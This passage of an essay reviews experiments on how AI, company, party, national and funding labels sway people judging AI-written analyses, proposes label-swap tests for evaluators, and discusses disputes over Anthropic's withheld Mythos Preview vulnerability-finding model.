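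The effect is unusually large compared with those in most other label experiments, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on its exact size. Participants read short comments by strangers, all under a single label. They knew they were looking for bad reasoning, and half of the comments contained it. A two-page safety analysis gives an evaluator more to work with, but its flaws may be harder to find. The three language models tested barely responded to the labels, but other model judges might respond more.

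### Experiments on "AI-generated" labels

Other experiments have found much smaller effects. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had generated the message, some that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest nothing about the author. They stated their support for the policy before and after reading.

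Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human label, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more. The difference between the AI label and no label was close to zero. The labels also didn't significantly affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Of the people who saw a label, 92.0 percent believed it, so inattention can't explain these results.

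This is good evidence against a large effect on persuasion, at least for messages like these. The researchers recruited enough people to detect a difference of three points, so the study could have missed a smaller one. When they left out participants who disbelieved the label, the AI label's disadvantage grew to 1.82 points (p = 0.063). But this removed 57 people from the human-label arm and only 29 from the AI-label arm, so the comparison of all participants is safer. Older participants were an exception to the null result, as messages with the AI label persuaded them 3.13 points less than messages with the human label.

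The experiment also shows that participants who see no label still form beliefs about the source. In that arm, 39 percent thought a human had written the message, 31 percent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. An organiser who finds no difference between the "AI" and "no label" arms may partly be comparing people who were told that the author is an AI with people who guessed it.

Gallegos and colleagues and Nahar and colleagues may disagree less than it seems. Gallegos and colleagues used policy messages that relied on evidence and logic, and they had corrected the factual errors, so participants had few flaws to overlook. For sound comments, Nahar and colleagues found no label effect either. Perhaps labels matter mainly when an argument is weak. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of health communication, describes studies by Ji and Zhang that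 offer some support. An "AI-written" label made messages less persuasive, but strong arguments partly made up for it. Still, supporting a policy is different from rating the logic of a comment, and an experiment that measured both responses to strong and weak arguments would be a better test.

Some experiments find that people respond less well to AI once they know it is AI. The same review describes work by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. The conversations reduced belief in the theories, and reduced it more when participants thought they were talking to a human. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It’s AI* (2025), participants generally preferred AI answers to human ones, but their preference shrank considerably when they learned which answers came from AI.

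For *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one small incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a rival version of each. Each of 556 people judged five of these pairs, picking the passage that better matched a given style. They chose the AI passage 55.3 percent of the time with no labels, 47.8 percent with true labels and 61.5 percent with the human and AI labels swapped. The gap between true and swapped labels was 13.7 percentage points.

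That is clear evidence that the labels changed people's choices. It doesn't show whether the labels made the choices worse, because there is no official answer about which passage is better "Cockney". Each labelled pair had one human label and one AI label, so participants could have been rewarding the human or penalising the AI. The human label also named Queneau, whose reputation may have led people to favour that passage.

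Before most of these experiments, the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) had already found mixed results. In one study it covers, people thought an adviser was less competent when they learned it was an AI, but were just as willing to use or share its advice, so the label's apparent effect depended on which outcome was measured. A meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. It found that AI did as well as human communicators at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but worse at changing stated intentions. This comparison is broader than putting two labels on the same text, but it also suggests that dislike of AI sources often doesn't affect what people do.

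### Why evaluators' reasons don't settle it

Evaluators' own explanations of why they accepted or rejected an analysis may be wrong, although asking for them would be much easier than measuring the label's effect. People can give convincing reasons for choices they never made. This can happen when they don't notice that someone has switched their choice, a failure psychologists call "choice blindness".

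In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to read pairs of AI responses, pick the better one and explain why. On four trials per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91 percent of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Their explanations on those trials were about as long as the explanations of their actual choices and took about as much time.

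One pair of answers explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose the answer that described the connection with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for its specific and accurate information.

Some participants were not completely fooled. Some explanations fitted the original choice better than the response on the screen, and 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. Nine people who hadn't objected to any swaps described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people may have stayed silent out of politeness. The texts were also unfamiliar, and little depended on the choice. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people caught 13 percent of swaps between photographs of faces, but 33 to 50 percent of swaps involving their moral and political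 attitudes. Daniel would surely notice if someone changed his rejection of the booking agent to an approval.

But Daniel could know what he decided and still be wrong about why. In a much older experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people instead cited differences in quality that did not exist.

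The two experiments show that a fluent, specific reason is poor evidence of what caused a choice, but neither involved source labels, so they don't prove that Daniel's stated reason is false. In a study closer to his case, Haverals and Martin report that evaluators, both people and language models, treated the same feature of a passage as a merit or a fault depending on who had supposedly written it.

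An organiser can learn more from evaluators' reasons by comparing them across labels. Suppose 60 percent of evaluators who see the disliked name object that nobody tested hostile requests, but only 20 percent of those who see the liked name do. The objection is correct in both groups, but the difference shows that the name affected how many people raised it, which the organiser could not have learned from any single evaluator's explanation.

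### Swapping company names

Few experiments seem to have asked people to judge identical text labelled with different AI companies' names. Gallegos and colleagues list attribution to specific AI models as a question for future research, and note that people may trust a particular platform more or less than they trust AI in general. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether attacks on ChatGPT's political neutrality made it less persuasive, but all of the participants talked to ChatGPT. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) swapped the names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but the judges were the models themselves.

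In the survey *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), respondents ranked Claude above ChatGPT for trust by 59 to 41 percent and ChatGPT above Gemini by 60 to 40. Among people who had heard of ChatGPT but never used it, 54 percent placed it among their three most trusted assistants, and the equivalent figure for Gemini was 60 percent. These people can't be relying on their own experience of the product. But the survey didn't ask anyone to judge a piece of text, and people who trust one brand more than another might still accept and reject the same analyses from both.

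Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, had 24 students compare answers from GPT, Gemini and Claude to ten questions about digital circuits. The students knew which model had produced each answer, and most often preferred GPT. Every model was wrong on seven of the questions, yet the students judged a wrong answer correct 68 percent of the time. This is serious over-reliance, but the model names may not have caused it. The students saw each answer only under its own model's name, so the study can't separate a preference for the GPT name from a preference for the way GPT writes.

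For now, an organisation that wants to know how company names affect its own evaluators will probably have to run the test itself. A hospital with ten evaluators can't put 390 in each arm, but it can collect many judgements from each person. Suppose every evaluator reads 40 analyses, half sound and half flawed, with each developer's name on 20 of them. If the true rates match the invented example, the gap measured for one person will have a margin of error of about plus or minus 27 points, which is too wide to show that Daniel is biased. Averaging over ten people with similar gaps reduces the margin to about 8 points, which is small enough to detect a gap of 30.

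The drawback is that evaluators who see several names may guess the purpose and judge more evenly than they normally would. Haverals and Martin kept each participant to one labelling condition for this reason. The hospital can make guessing harder by adding a few other developers' names and never showing an evaluator the same analysis twice. Afterwards it should tell the evaluators what it did, as Nahar and colleagues told theirs. It should also keep the test analyses separate from real approvals, since half of them are deliberately wrong.

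## Checking for party and national loyalty

In the United States, an evaluator's party now helps predict whether a company's name will please or annoy them. Axios and the polling firm Harris rank the reputations of 100 well-known companies each year. In 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. In the ranking published in May 2026, the gap was 12 points, and the gaps for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X had also widened. The gap for Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was only 1 point, although the company had angered the Trump administration earlier that year by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

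These gaps are less precise than they look. According to The Harris Poll, about 325 people rated each company. If 130 of them came from each party, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on a party gap would be about 5 points. OpenAI's 12-point gap would still exceed that, but Anthropic's true gap could be as large as 6 points. People also rated only companies they said they knew. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90 percent of adults had heard of ChatGPT and 51 percent had heard of Claude, so Anthropic's raters may have been an unusual group. That might also explain why Anthropic ranked 15th out of 100 companies in the Harris poll but did badly in Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a consultancy's poll of registered voters, where unfavourable views of it outnumbered favourable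 ones by at least 20 points.

The party divide is also new. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about AI. Republicans had been more worried in earlier years. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that by October 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The two polls used different questions, so comparing them doesn't show how much the gap grew, but they are consistent with the Harris figures.

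Few people in either party trust AI companies to give safety enough priority. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* describes a December 2025 poll for the advocacy group Demand Progress in which 18 percent of Republicans and 8 percent of Democrats did.

None of these polls asked anyone to judge an analysis.

### Warning people about ChatGPT's politics

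Around the end of 2025, DiGiuseppe and Robison ran their experiment on attacks on ChatGPT's neutrality. Each of the 2,144 American participants held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants rated how strongly they held the belief, from 0 to 4, then discussed it with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

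Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens:

- A blank waiting screen, as a control.
- A general notice that no AI system is perfectly neutral, and that developers try to reduce bias.
- A warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. Republicans read about progressive websites and mainstream media, while Democrats read about cable news, X and conservative websites.
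- A slightly stronger version of that warning, with true facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each group also saw a photograph of him with a politician from the other side.

Belief in the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points after the blank screen, 0.93 after the warning about training data, and 0.86 after the strong warning, which included Altman. The strong warning therefore removed 28 percent of ChatGPT's effect (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40 percent). It also reduced the share of people who gave up the belief altogether from 34.4 to 22.1 percent. The general notice made almost no difference.

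The facts about Altman seem to have added little. The difference between 0.93 and 0.86 is well within the experiment's margin of error, so most of the effect may have come from the claim about how ChatGPT acquired its slant. But nobody saw the facts about Altman alone, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a chief executive's politics would have without that claim.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also looked at how people behaved in the conversations. They had a language model read pairs of transcripts and pick the one in which the person argued more, and then the one in which the person was more dismissive. People who had seen the strong warning wrote more and argued more, but they weren't noticeably more dismissive and didn't lose interest. Afterwards they rated ChatGPT as less persuasive and were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

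### Loyalty or common sense

DiGiuseppe and Robison think the extra arguing looks most like motivated reasoning, in which a threat to one's party prompts a search for counterarguments. But just before ChatGPT tried to change the participants' minds about economics, they had read that it might slant its answers on political and economic subjects. That warning raised m from the earlier calculation, the chance that the source would have said the same thing whatever the evidence. A sensible person with no party might discount such a source and question it more closely.

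One way to tell the two explanations apart is to check the direction of the supposed bias. Suppose a Democrat who believes that tax cuts pay for themselves reads that ChatGPT leans right, and ChatGPT then argues that tax cuts don't pay for themselves. A right-leaning source would be unlikely to argue this, so the warning gives the Democrat no good reason to discount the argument, and perhaps a reason to take it more seriously. Yet the warnings still reduced persuasion when the researchers accounted for whether a misconception fitted the participant's party, which counts against the common-sense explanation.

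The loyalty explanation also has a problem. If the warnings worked by provoking party feeling, they should have worked best on strong partisans and on people most hostile to the other side. The researchers found no sign of either, though subgroup comparisons are less precise than the main result and could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers and I may read "biased" differently from the participants, who could have taken it to mean "unreliable" without thinking about which side the bias favored.

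A fifth screen saying that ChatGPT leaned towards the participant's own party would have helped to separate party loyalty from concern for accuracy. People who care only about accuracy should be wary of a slant towards either party, while loyal partisans might be less wary of a slant towards their own.

It would also have helped if ChatGPT had argued for something false in half of the conversations. It always defended the economists' view, so if the economists are right, any persuasion lost because of the warning was under-reliance. The same warning might have protected people from a bad argument. The experiment shows that the warning made people harder to persuade, but not whether it changed how well they could tell good arguments from bad ones.

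### An American name and a Chinese name

For national loyalty, the closest experiment is in *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026). In April 2026, 403 Americans read about a new AI system, described either as "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or as "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one. Both names were made up, and everyone actually talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. For three rounds, it argued against the participant's view on either whether national security requires some government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

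Before the conversation, the Chinese label "ZhengheAI" lowered participants' ratings of the AI's good intentions and integrity by 0.26 standard deviations compared with "DiscoveryAI" (p = 0.009). Their ratings of its competence were almost identical under the two names (p = 0.976). This matches the distinction Mayer and colleagues drew between ability and two other grounds for trust, benevolence and integrity.

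The suspicion didn't seem to affect how participants responded to the system. On average, they moved about 10 points towards its position on a 100-point scale, and Liu and colleagues detected no difference between the labels (p = 0.30). Participants rated the two systems as about equally objective afterwards. Of the 1,209 messages they wrote, only 10 disparaged the AI or its origin, six to the system labelled Chinese and four to the one labelled American.

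Liu and colleagues also measured collective narcissism, a defensive belief in the greatness of one's own nation. People who scored high on it changed their views less under both labels. If the researchers had tested only "ZhengheAI", they could easily have mistaken general stubbornness for national bias.

### Why the results might differ

Sample size could explain why a party warning mattered and a rival country's name did not, and it needs checking before other explanations. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strong warning reduced persuasion by 0.34 points, which is 0.22 standard deviations in their statistical model and about 0.24 when divided by the standard deviation they report. Liu and colleagues planned for effects of 0.28 standard deviations or more. With 403 people, they had roughly a 60 to 67 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the warning's.

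They also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out differences larger than a chosen size. It ruled out differences larger than 0.28 in either direction (p = 0.037), but not a difference of 0.24. Recalculating the test from their published statistics with bounds of 0.24 gives a p-value of about 0.09, so it would have failed.

Liu and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of 12, meaning that the data are twelve times as probable if the label has no effect as they are under the alternative hypothesis. This does not rule out a small effect, because the alternative in this method allows for very large effects, which makes a small one look like nothing. In a sample of this size, a difference just big enough to be statistically significant would still have produced a Bayes factor of about 3 in favour of no difference.

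The transcripts provide better evidence for the null result. A model judge that didn't know which label a participant had seen rated how much each message agreed with the system's position. Between the first and third rounds, people moved by almost exactly the same amount under both labels, and this time the equivalence test ruled out differences larger than 0.20. The judge's ratings only modestly matched participants' own reports of how far they had moved, and the researchers treat this analysis as exploratory. Still, it's now less likely that the study missed an effect as large as the warning's because its sample was small.

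Another difference is that the party warning gave the source of ChatGPT's slant and the subjects it might affect, including the subject of the conversation. The Chinese label gave only a nationality, in a paragraph that also praised the system as state-of-the-art. A Chinese company has no obvious reason to want Americans to hold a particular opinion about whether social media makes people stupid. Liu and colleagues suggest testing topics on which the two countries' interests conflict, such as Taiwan or trade. It would be reasonable for an evaluator to ignore the developer's country on social media but consider it on Taiwan, so a label gap on Taiwan alone would not be evidence of prejudice.

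I find this the most convincing explanation of the contrast, partly because it fits DiGiuseppe and Robison's results. Their general notice about bias, which didn't give the direction of the bias, had no effect, while the warning that did give it had most of the effect even without Altman. The comparison is imperfect because the general notice also reassured people that developers were working on the problem.

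Another difference between the companies is that nobody had used or read about "ZhengheAI", whereas nearly everyone had heard of ChatGPT. It isn't obvious how this affected the results. Existing arguments about ChatGPT's politics may have made the warning more believable, but people who had used ChatGPT could also have relied on their own experience of it. Participants had little besides nationality to judge ZhengheAI by, so a strong national prejudice could easily have shown in their answers.

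Liu and colleagues offer another explanation, that Americans feel more immediate hostility towards the other party than towards China. That is plausible, but if it were right, the most hostile partisans should have reacted most to the warning about ChatGPT, and they didn't.

An experiment with real companies could settle some of this by varying a company's party or national association separately from the reason to expect bias. It would need about 545 people in each of four groups to detect whether seeing the reason changes the association's effect by 0.24 standard deviations.

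### DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China

Liu and colleagues could not repeat their experiment in China, but a survey there found a similar split between warmth and perceived competence, using real products instead of swapped labels. In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China in early 2025 about DeepSeek, which is Chinese, and ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, respondents gave DeepSeek 3.44 and ChatGPT 3.18 for affective trust, which covers things like expecting support and being willing to share feelings. Scores for cognitive trust, which is about competence and reliability, were closer, at 3.58 and 3.50.

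DeepSeek's advantage over ChatGPT depended on how much people trusted their government's handling of AI. The two were almost level on affective and cognitive trust among people with low trust in that handling, while DeepSeek led by 0.43 points on affective trust and 0.19 on cognitive trust among those with high trust.

This could be national loyalty, but the products also differ. DeepSeek may write more natural Chinese, and people in mainland China usually need a workaround to reach ChatGPT. These differences might explain why DeepSeek scored higher overall, but they less easily explain why its lead grew with trust in the government, unless people who trust the government also use DeepSeek more or for different things. Many respondents were students. No respondent judged an analysis, so the survey can't show whether they accept more of DeepSeek's mistakes.

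### Slant that people see without a name

Some complaints about an AI system's politics have nothing to do with its label. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes research in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers to political questions without saying which model had written them. The answers came from 24 models and covered 30 topics. Both Democrats and Republicans judged that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views.

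Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people of both parties saw a left slant in nearly all of the models' answers on 18 of the 30 questions. They saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's. Elon Musk's company xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased output, came second. On average, raters saw DeepSeek's models as close to neutral. Raters going by company name would probably have ranked the companies rather differently, which is further evidence that these raters were reacting to the text.

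A slant that both parties see isn't necessarily a factual error. One question was whether to abolish the death penalty, and people can agree on the facts about that and still want different things. Hall points out that an answer's accuracy may not match how neutral users find it. Republicans also saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, so removing the name didn't stop readers' own politics from influencing their ratings.

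DiGiuseppe and Robison warned Republicans that ChatGPT leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right. Only the first claim had some support from what people of both parties see in its answers, yet both warnings worked, with no significant difference between the parties (p = 0.40). Participants had no easy way to check either claim before the conversation started, so they may have taken it on trust. Anyone briefing evaluators about a developer's bias should therefore check the evidence first, because a weak accusation may influence them as much as a sound one.

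Suppose Daniel objects that the hospital's safety analysis came from a left-leaning model. He may be right about how the model answers questions on the death penalty. But he needs a reason to think this slant affects judgements about patient records before he counts it against the analysis, and it's difficult to think of one. The hostile requests would still be missing if the model leaned right.

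### When an AI source reduces party bias

An AI source can sometimes get a fairer hearing from partisans than a human one. The Institute for Public Relations summarises an experiment by Myojung Chung and colleagues in which 645 Americans read a false post about one of the parties and then a fact-check correcting it. Partisans found the correction less credible when it cleared the other party. That bias was significantly smaller when the fact-check carried an AI or crowdsourcing label, but it remained when the label named human experts. Participants trusted the human experts most overall, and still disregarded them when the correction was unwelcome. (The summary gives conflicting results for fact-checks by humans and AI together.)

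*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) reports a similar result from 1,000 people who rated 21 political headlines. Some saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline's credibility, and others saw a political-bias label from the news service GroundNews. The GroundNews labels raised accuracy ratings for headlines that suited the reader's politics, but readers discounted the labels on headlines that didn't. ChatGPT's assessments had a more even effect.

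The comparison is a little unfair to GroundNews, since telling readers which way a story leans almost invites them to take sides, whereas ChatGPT rated accuracy. Party still mattered when ChatGPT rated a headline "somewhat accurate", as people were nearly twice as likely to want to share it if it came from their own side. An equal effect on both parties is also only useful if the assessments are right, because wrong ones could mislead both equally.

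AI may benefit in these experiments from seeming nonpartisan. If so, the advantage could fade as AI companies acquire political reputations. Most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's bias, but a few sentences were enough to give other participants one.

### Testing evaluators for loyalty

An organisation can check its own evaluators for loyalty by running a label-swap test, in which people judge the same analyses under randomly assigned names, and also asking whom each evaluator favours. The organiser should ask this before anyone sees an analysis, preferably some weeks before and among other questions. Evaluators asked afterwards may report liking a company less because they have just rejected its work, and those asked for their party just before the test may guess what it is for.

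Party is only a rough guide to what people think of AI. In a poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 51 percent of Republicans said AI was good for society and 47 percent said it was bad. It's more useful to ask evaluators how warmly they feel towards each developer and country, on a scale from 0 to 100, and to ask them separately how honest and competent they think each developer is, and why. Staff may reasonably not want their employer to know their politics, and the law may restrict such questions in some places, so someone outside the organisation should collect and keep the answers.

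The organiser then compares the label gap among people who like a developer with the gap among people who dislike it. Suppose half the evaluators like company A and half dislike it, nobody has strong feelings about company B, and half the analyses are sound.

| Evaluators | Name shown | Sound accepted | Flawed accepted | All accepted | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like A | A | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
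| Like A | B | 86% | 24% | 55% | 81% |
| Dislike A | A | 60% | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Dislike A | B | 86% | 24% | 55% | 81% |

Averaged over everybody, evaluators accept 55 percent of analyses under either name, so the ordinary label gap is zero. But people who like A accept 15 points more under A's name, and people who dislike A accept 15 points less. The difference between these gaps, which statisticians call the interaction between allegiance and label, is

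(70 − 55) − (40 − 55) = 30 points

An organiser who calculated only the average would have declared the evaluators unbiased, although A's name costs each group 11 points of accuracy.

If acceptance were instead 15 points lower under A's name in both groups, the average gap would be 15 points and the interaction would be zero. Loyalty or hostility to A would then be a poor explanation for the gap, and the organiser should look for something the groups share, such as knowledge of A's record.

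If each person judges a single analysis, it takes about 82 people in each of the four rows to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction of 30 points. A hospital with five evaluators on each side, each judging 20 analyses under each name, would have a margin of error of about 16 points, which is small enough to detect the gap in the table if people on the same side behave alike. One very partisan evaluator among five could produce a similar average, so the organiser should also look at the individual results.

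Even a clear interaction doesn't prove motivated trust or distrust, since the evaluators weren't randomly assigned their opinions, and those who dislike A may know something that justifies distrusting it. The organiser therefore needs their reasons, and can check any complaint about A's record. But a bad record wouldn't explain why they reject sound analyses that include the supporting evidence.

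The organiser also has to look for errors on both sides. In the table, people who like A make their extra mistakes on flawed analyses, accepting 50 percent instead of 24, while those who dislike A make theirs on sound ones, accepting 60 percent instead of 86. A test that used only flawed analyses would make Ruth's side look biased and Daniel's look slightly better than normal. A test that used only sound analyses would do the reverse.

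National loyalty is harder to check, because an organisation's evaluators often all come from one country. If they accept less under a Chinese name than under an American one, the organiser has no opposing group to compare them with. The organiser can compare people who feel strongly attached to their country with people who don't, as Liu and colleagues did. But it would be better to borrow evaluators from a partner organisation abroad and give them the same analyses with the same names.

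## Separating a developer's motives from its evidence

A label-swap test can't be run on an announcement that only one company has made. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and attacking weaknesses in software that the company would not release it to the public. Some readers took this as candour from a company giving up sales to protect people. Others took it as advertising. It could also be read as a bid for regulation that Anthropic could meet more easily than its smaller rivals. All three readings are claims about Anthropic's motives, and more than one may be right.

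If an interpretation of a developer's motives fits every possible announcement, no announcement can test it. A critic who is sure that Anthropic cares only about money can say that it withholds a model to create mystique, or releases one because it puts profit before safety. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported this alongside the critics' old charge of "doom marketing", which they apparently apply even to a proposal that would slow the company's own business. An admirer can likewise take a withheld model as a sign of responsibility and a released one as a sign of good safeguards. Neither reader has learned anything from the announcements, though both may feel that events have proved them right.

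Even knowing a company's motive for certain wouldn't settle whether its claim is true, because companies want investors whether their models are extraordinary or ordinary. The motive does raise m in the earlier formula, the probability that the company would have made the claim regardless of whether it was true. That is a reason to give less weight to the company's word alone, but not to a test that somebody else designed and ran.

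### Doctors and drug-company money

The best controlled evidence on this comes from medicine. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues invited 503 American specialists in internal medicine to read summaries of three trials of invented drugs, and 269 responded. They made each trial's rigour high, medium or low by varying features such as its size, blinding and length of follow-up. The funding statement named a large drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the US government's medical research agency) or no funder. Each physician saw all three levels of rigour and all three kinds of funding statement, in random combinations.

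| Comparison | Ratio of the odds that a physician would prescribe the drug |
|---|---|
| High rigour against medium | 3.07 |
| Low rigour against medium | 0.64 |
| Drug company against no funder named | 0.68 |
| Drug company against NIH | 0.52 |

If half of the physicians would prescribe a drug after an NIH-funded trial, an odds ratio of 0.52 means that about 34 percent would prescribe it after an otherwise identical company-funded trial. Part of that gap came from physicians favoring NIH trials, since the gap was smaller when company trials were compared with trials that named no funder. Physicians also rated the company trials as less rigorous and had less confidence in their results.

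A trial's rigour still affected physicians' willingness to prescribe more than its funding source did. The odds of prescribing were 4.8 times as high after a high-rigour trial as after a low-rigour one, and 1.9 times as high after an NIH trial as after a company trial. If the two effects multiply, the odds would have been about 1.6 times as high after a highly rigorous company trial as after a moderately rigorous NIH trial.

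Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that physicians marked down industry-funded research by similar amounts whether its quality was high or low. This seems like general strictness, but even a trial that looks rigorous deserves the discount if companies distort trials mainly through choices that don't show in the methods.

Jeffrey Drazen, editor of NEJM, which published the study, objected in an editorial that doctors should judge a trial by the quality of the information in the full report. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on NEJM's own blog, replied that even an eight-page article can't include every decision behind a trial. Even if its trial is large, randomised and blinded, a company might have left a negative study unpublished, replaced the planned outcome with a more flattering one, or compared its drug with a weak alternative.

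The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* accepts that a discount is rational if such practices are more common in industry research, but points out that a list of bad examples doesn't show how much more common they are. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* offers better evidence. It cites several studies in which industry-funded trials reached positive conclusions more often than other trials, as well as company documents, released through lawsuits, that reveal selective reporting. Some of the difference in conclusions could arise because companies pay to test drugs that already look promising. Doctors still had good reason to apply some discount, but nobody has shown that the discount they applied was the right size. Kesselheim's experiment can't show this, because its drugs were invented and had no true effects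 to compare with the physicians' judgements.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The physicians knew that the trials were fictional and the study was about funding, so some may have displayed the scepticism they thought a good doctor should have. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a later experiment with general practitioners, found no evidence of a large effect on their confidence. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* found none among Dutch psychiatrists, despite their stated attitudes towards the industry. People may therefore discount research for its funding less in practice than they say they do.

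### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It would give the model to 11 launch partners, such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software first. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

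*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave Anthropic's technical case. From the same set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while the company's previous best model had produced two in several hundred attempts. The researchers described some flaws in detail, including a 27-year-old one and a 16-year-old one that developers had since repaired. They could say little about the rest, because over 99 percent of them were still unrepaired and publishing the details would have helped attackers.

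Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some claims hard to verify. To partly compensate, they published digital fingerprints of various unreleased findings. When Anthropic releases the documents, anyone can check them against the fingerprints to confirm that they existed in April. They also reported that professional reviewers had examined 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of cases. From this they projected that the full set contained more than a thousand critical vulnerabilities and thousands of less severe but still serious ones.

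### Objections about the evidence

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew how often its model raised false alarms. Agreement about how severe the reported flaws are doesn't establish that rate. The rate matters because a tool that finds every real flaw but also reports thousands of imaginary ones still needs many skilled people to sort through its output. Schneier and Lie wrote that Anthropic seemed to be trying to act responsibly, and their objection would apply equally to a company they disliked.

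Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, also asked for a false-positive rate. In the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she added that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools. The security company Aisle seemed to supply part of that comparison when it reported that small, cheap models could recognise many of the flaws Anthropic had advertised.

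Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* focused on the 198 reviews from which Anthropic had projected thousands of serious flaws. The sample was probably not random, because Carlini and colleagues say they sent the most severe findings to the reviewers. The sample size is not the problem, since the margin of error on 89 percent would be only about 4 points in a random sample of 198.

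### Objections about the motive

Anthropic had obvious reasons to impress people. Nolan (2026) noted in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that investors valued the company at about $380 billion and that it was reportedly preparing to go public. Tom's Hardware argued that a company seeking large corporations and governments as customers loses little by refusing to sell to everyone else. Khlaaf thought the restriction served Anthropic's "safety first" image by presenting secrecy as a public service.

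These points may all be correct, but they would be just as correct if every claim about the model were true. The secrecy charge also shows how easily people fall into the correspondence bias. Security researchers usually keep a new flaw private for up to 90 days so that developers can fix it. Anthropic would probably have withheld most of the details whatever its motives. This convention doesn't explain why Anthropic left out the false-positive rate, which it could have published without helping an attacker.

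The critics had motives too. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" while the two companies were competing for business customers and preparing to sell shares. Days earlier, according to Schneier and Lie, OpenAI had decided not to release a cybersecurity model to the general public because of the danger. If Altman considers it marketing for Anthropic to withhold a model, he needs to explain how OpenAI's decision was different. Aisle has its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, so it benefits if people think they don't need Mythos.

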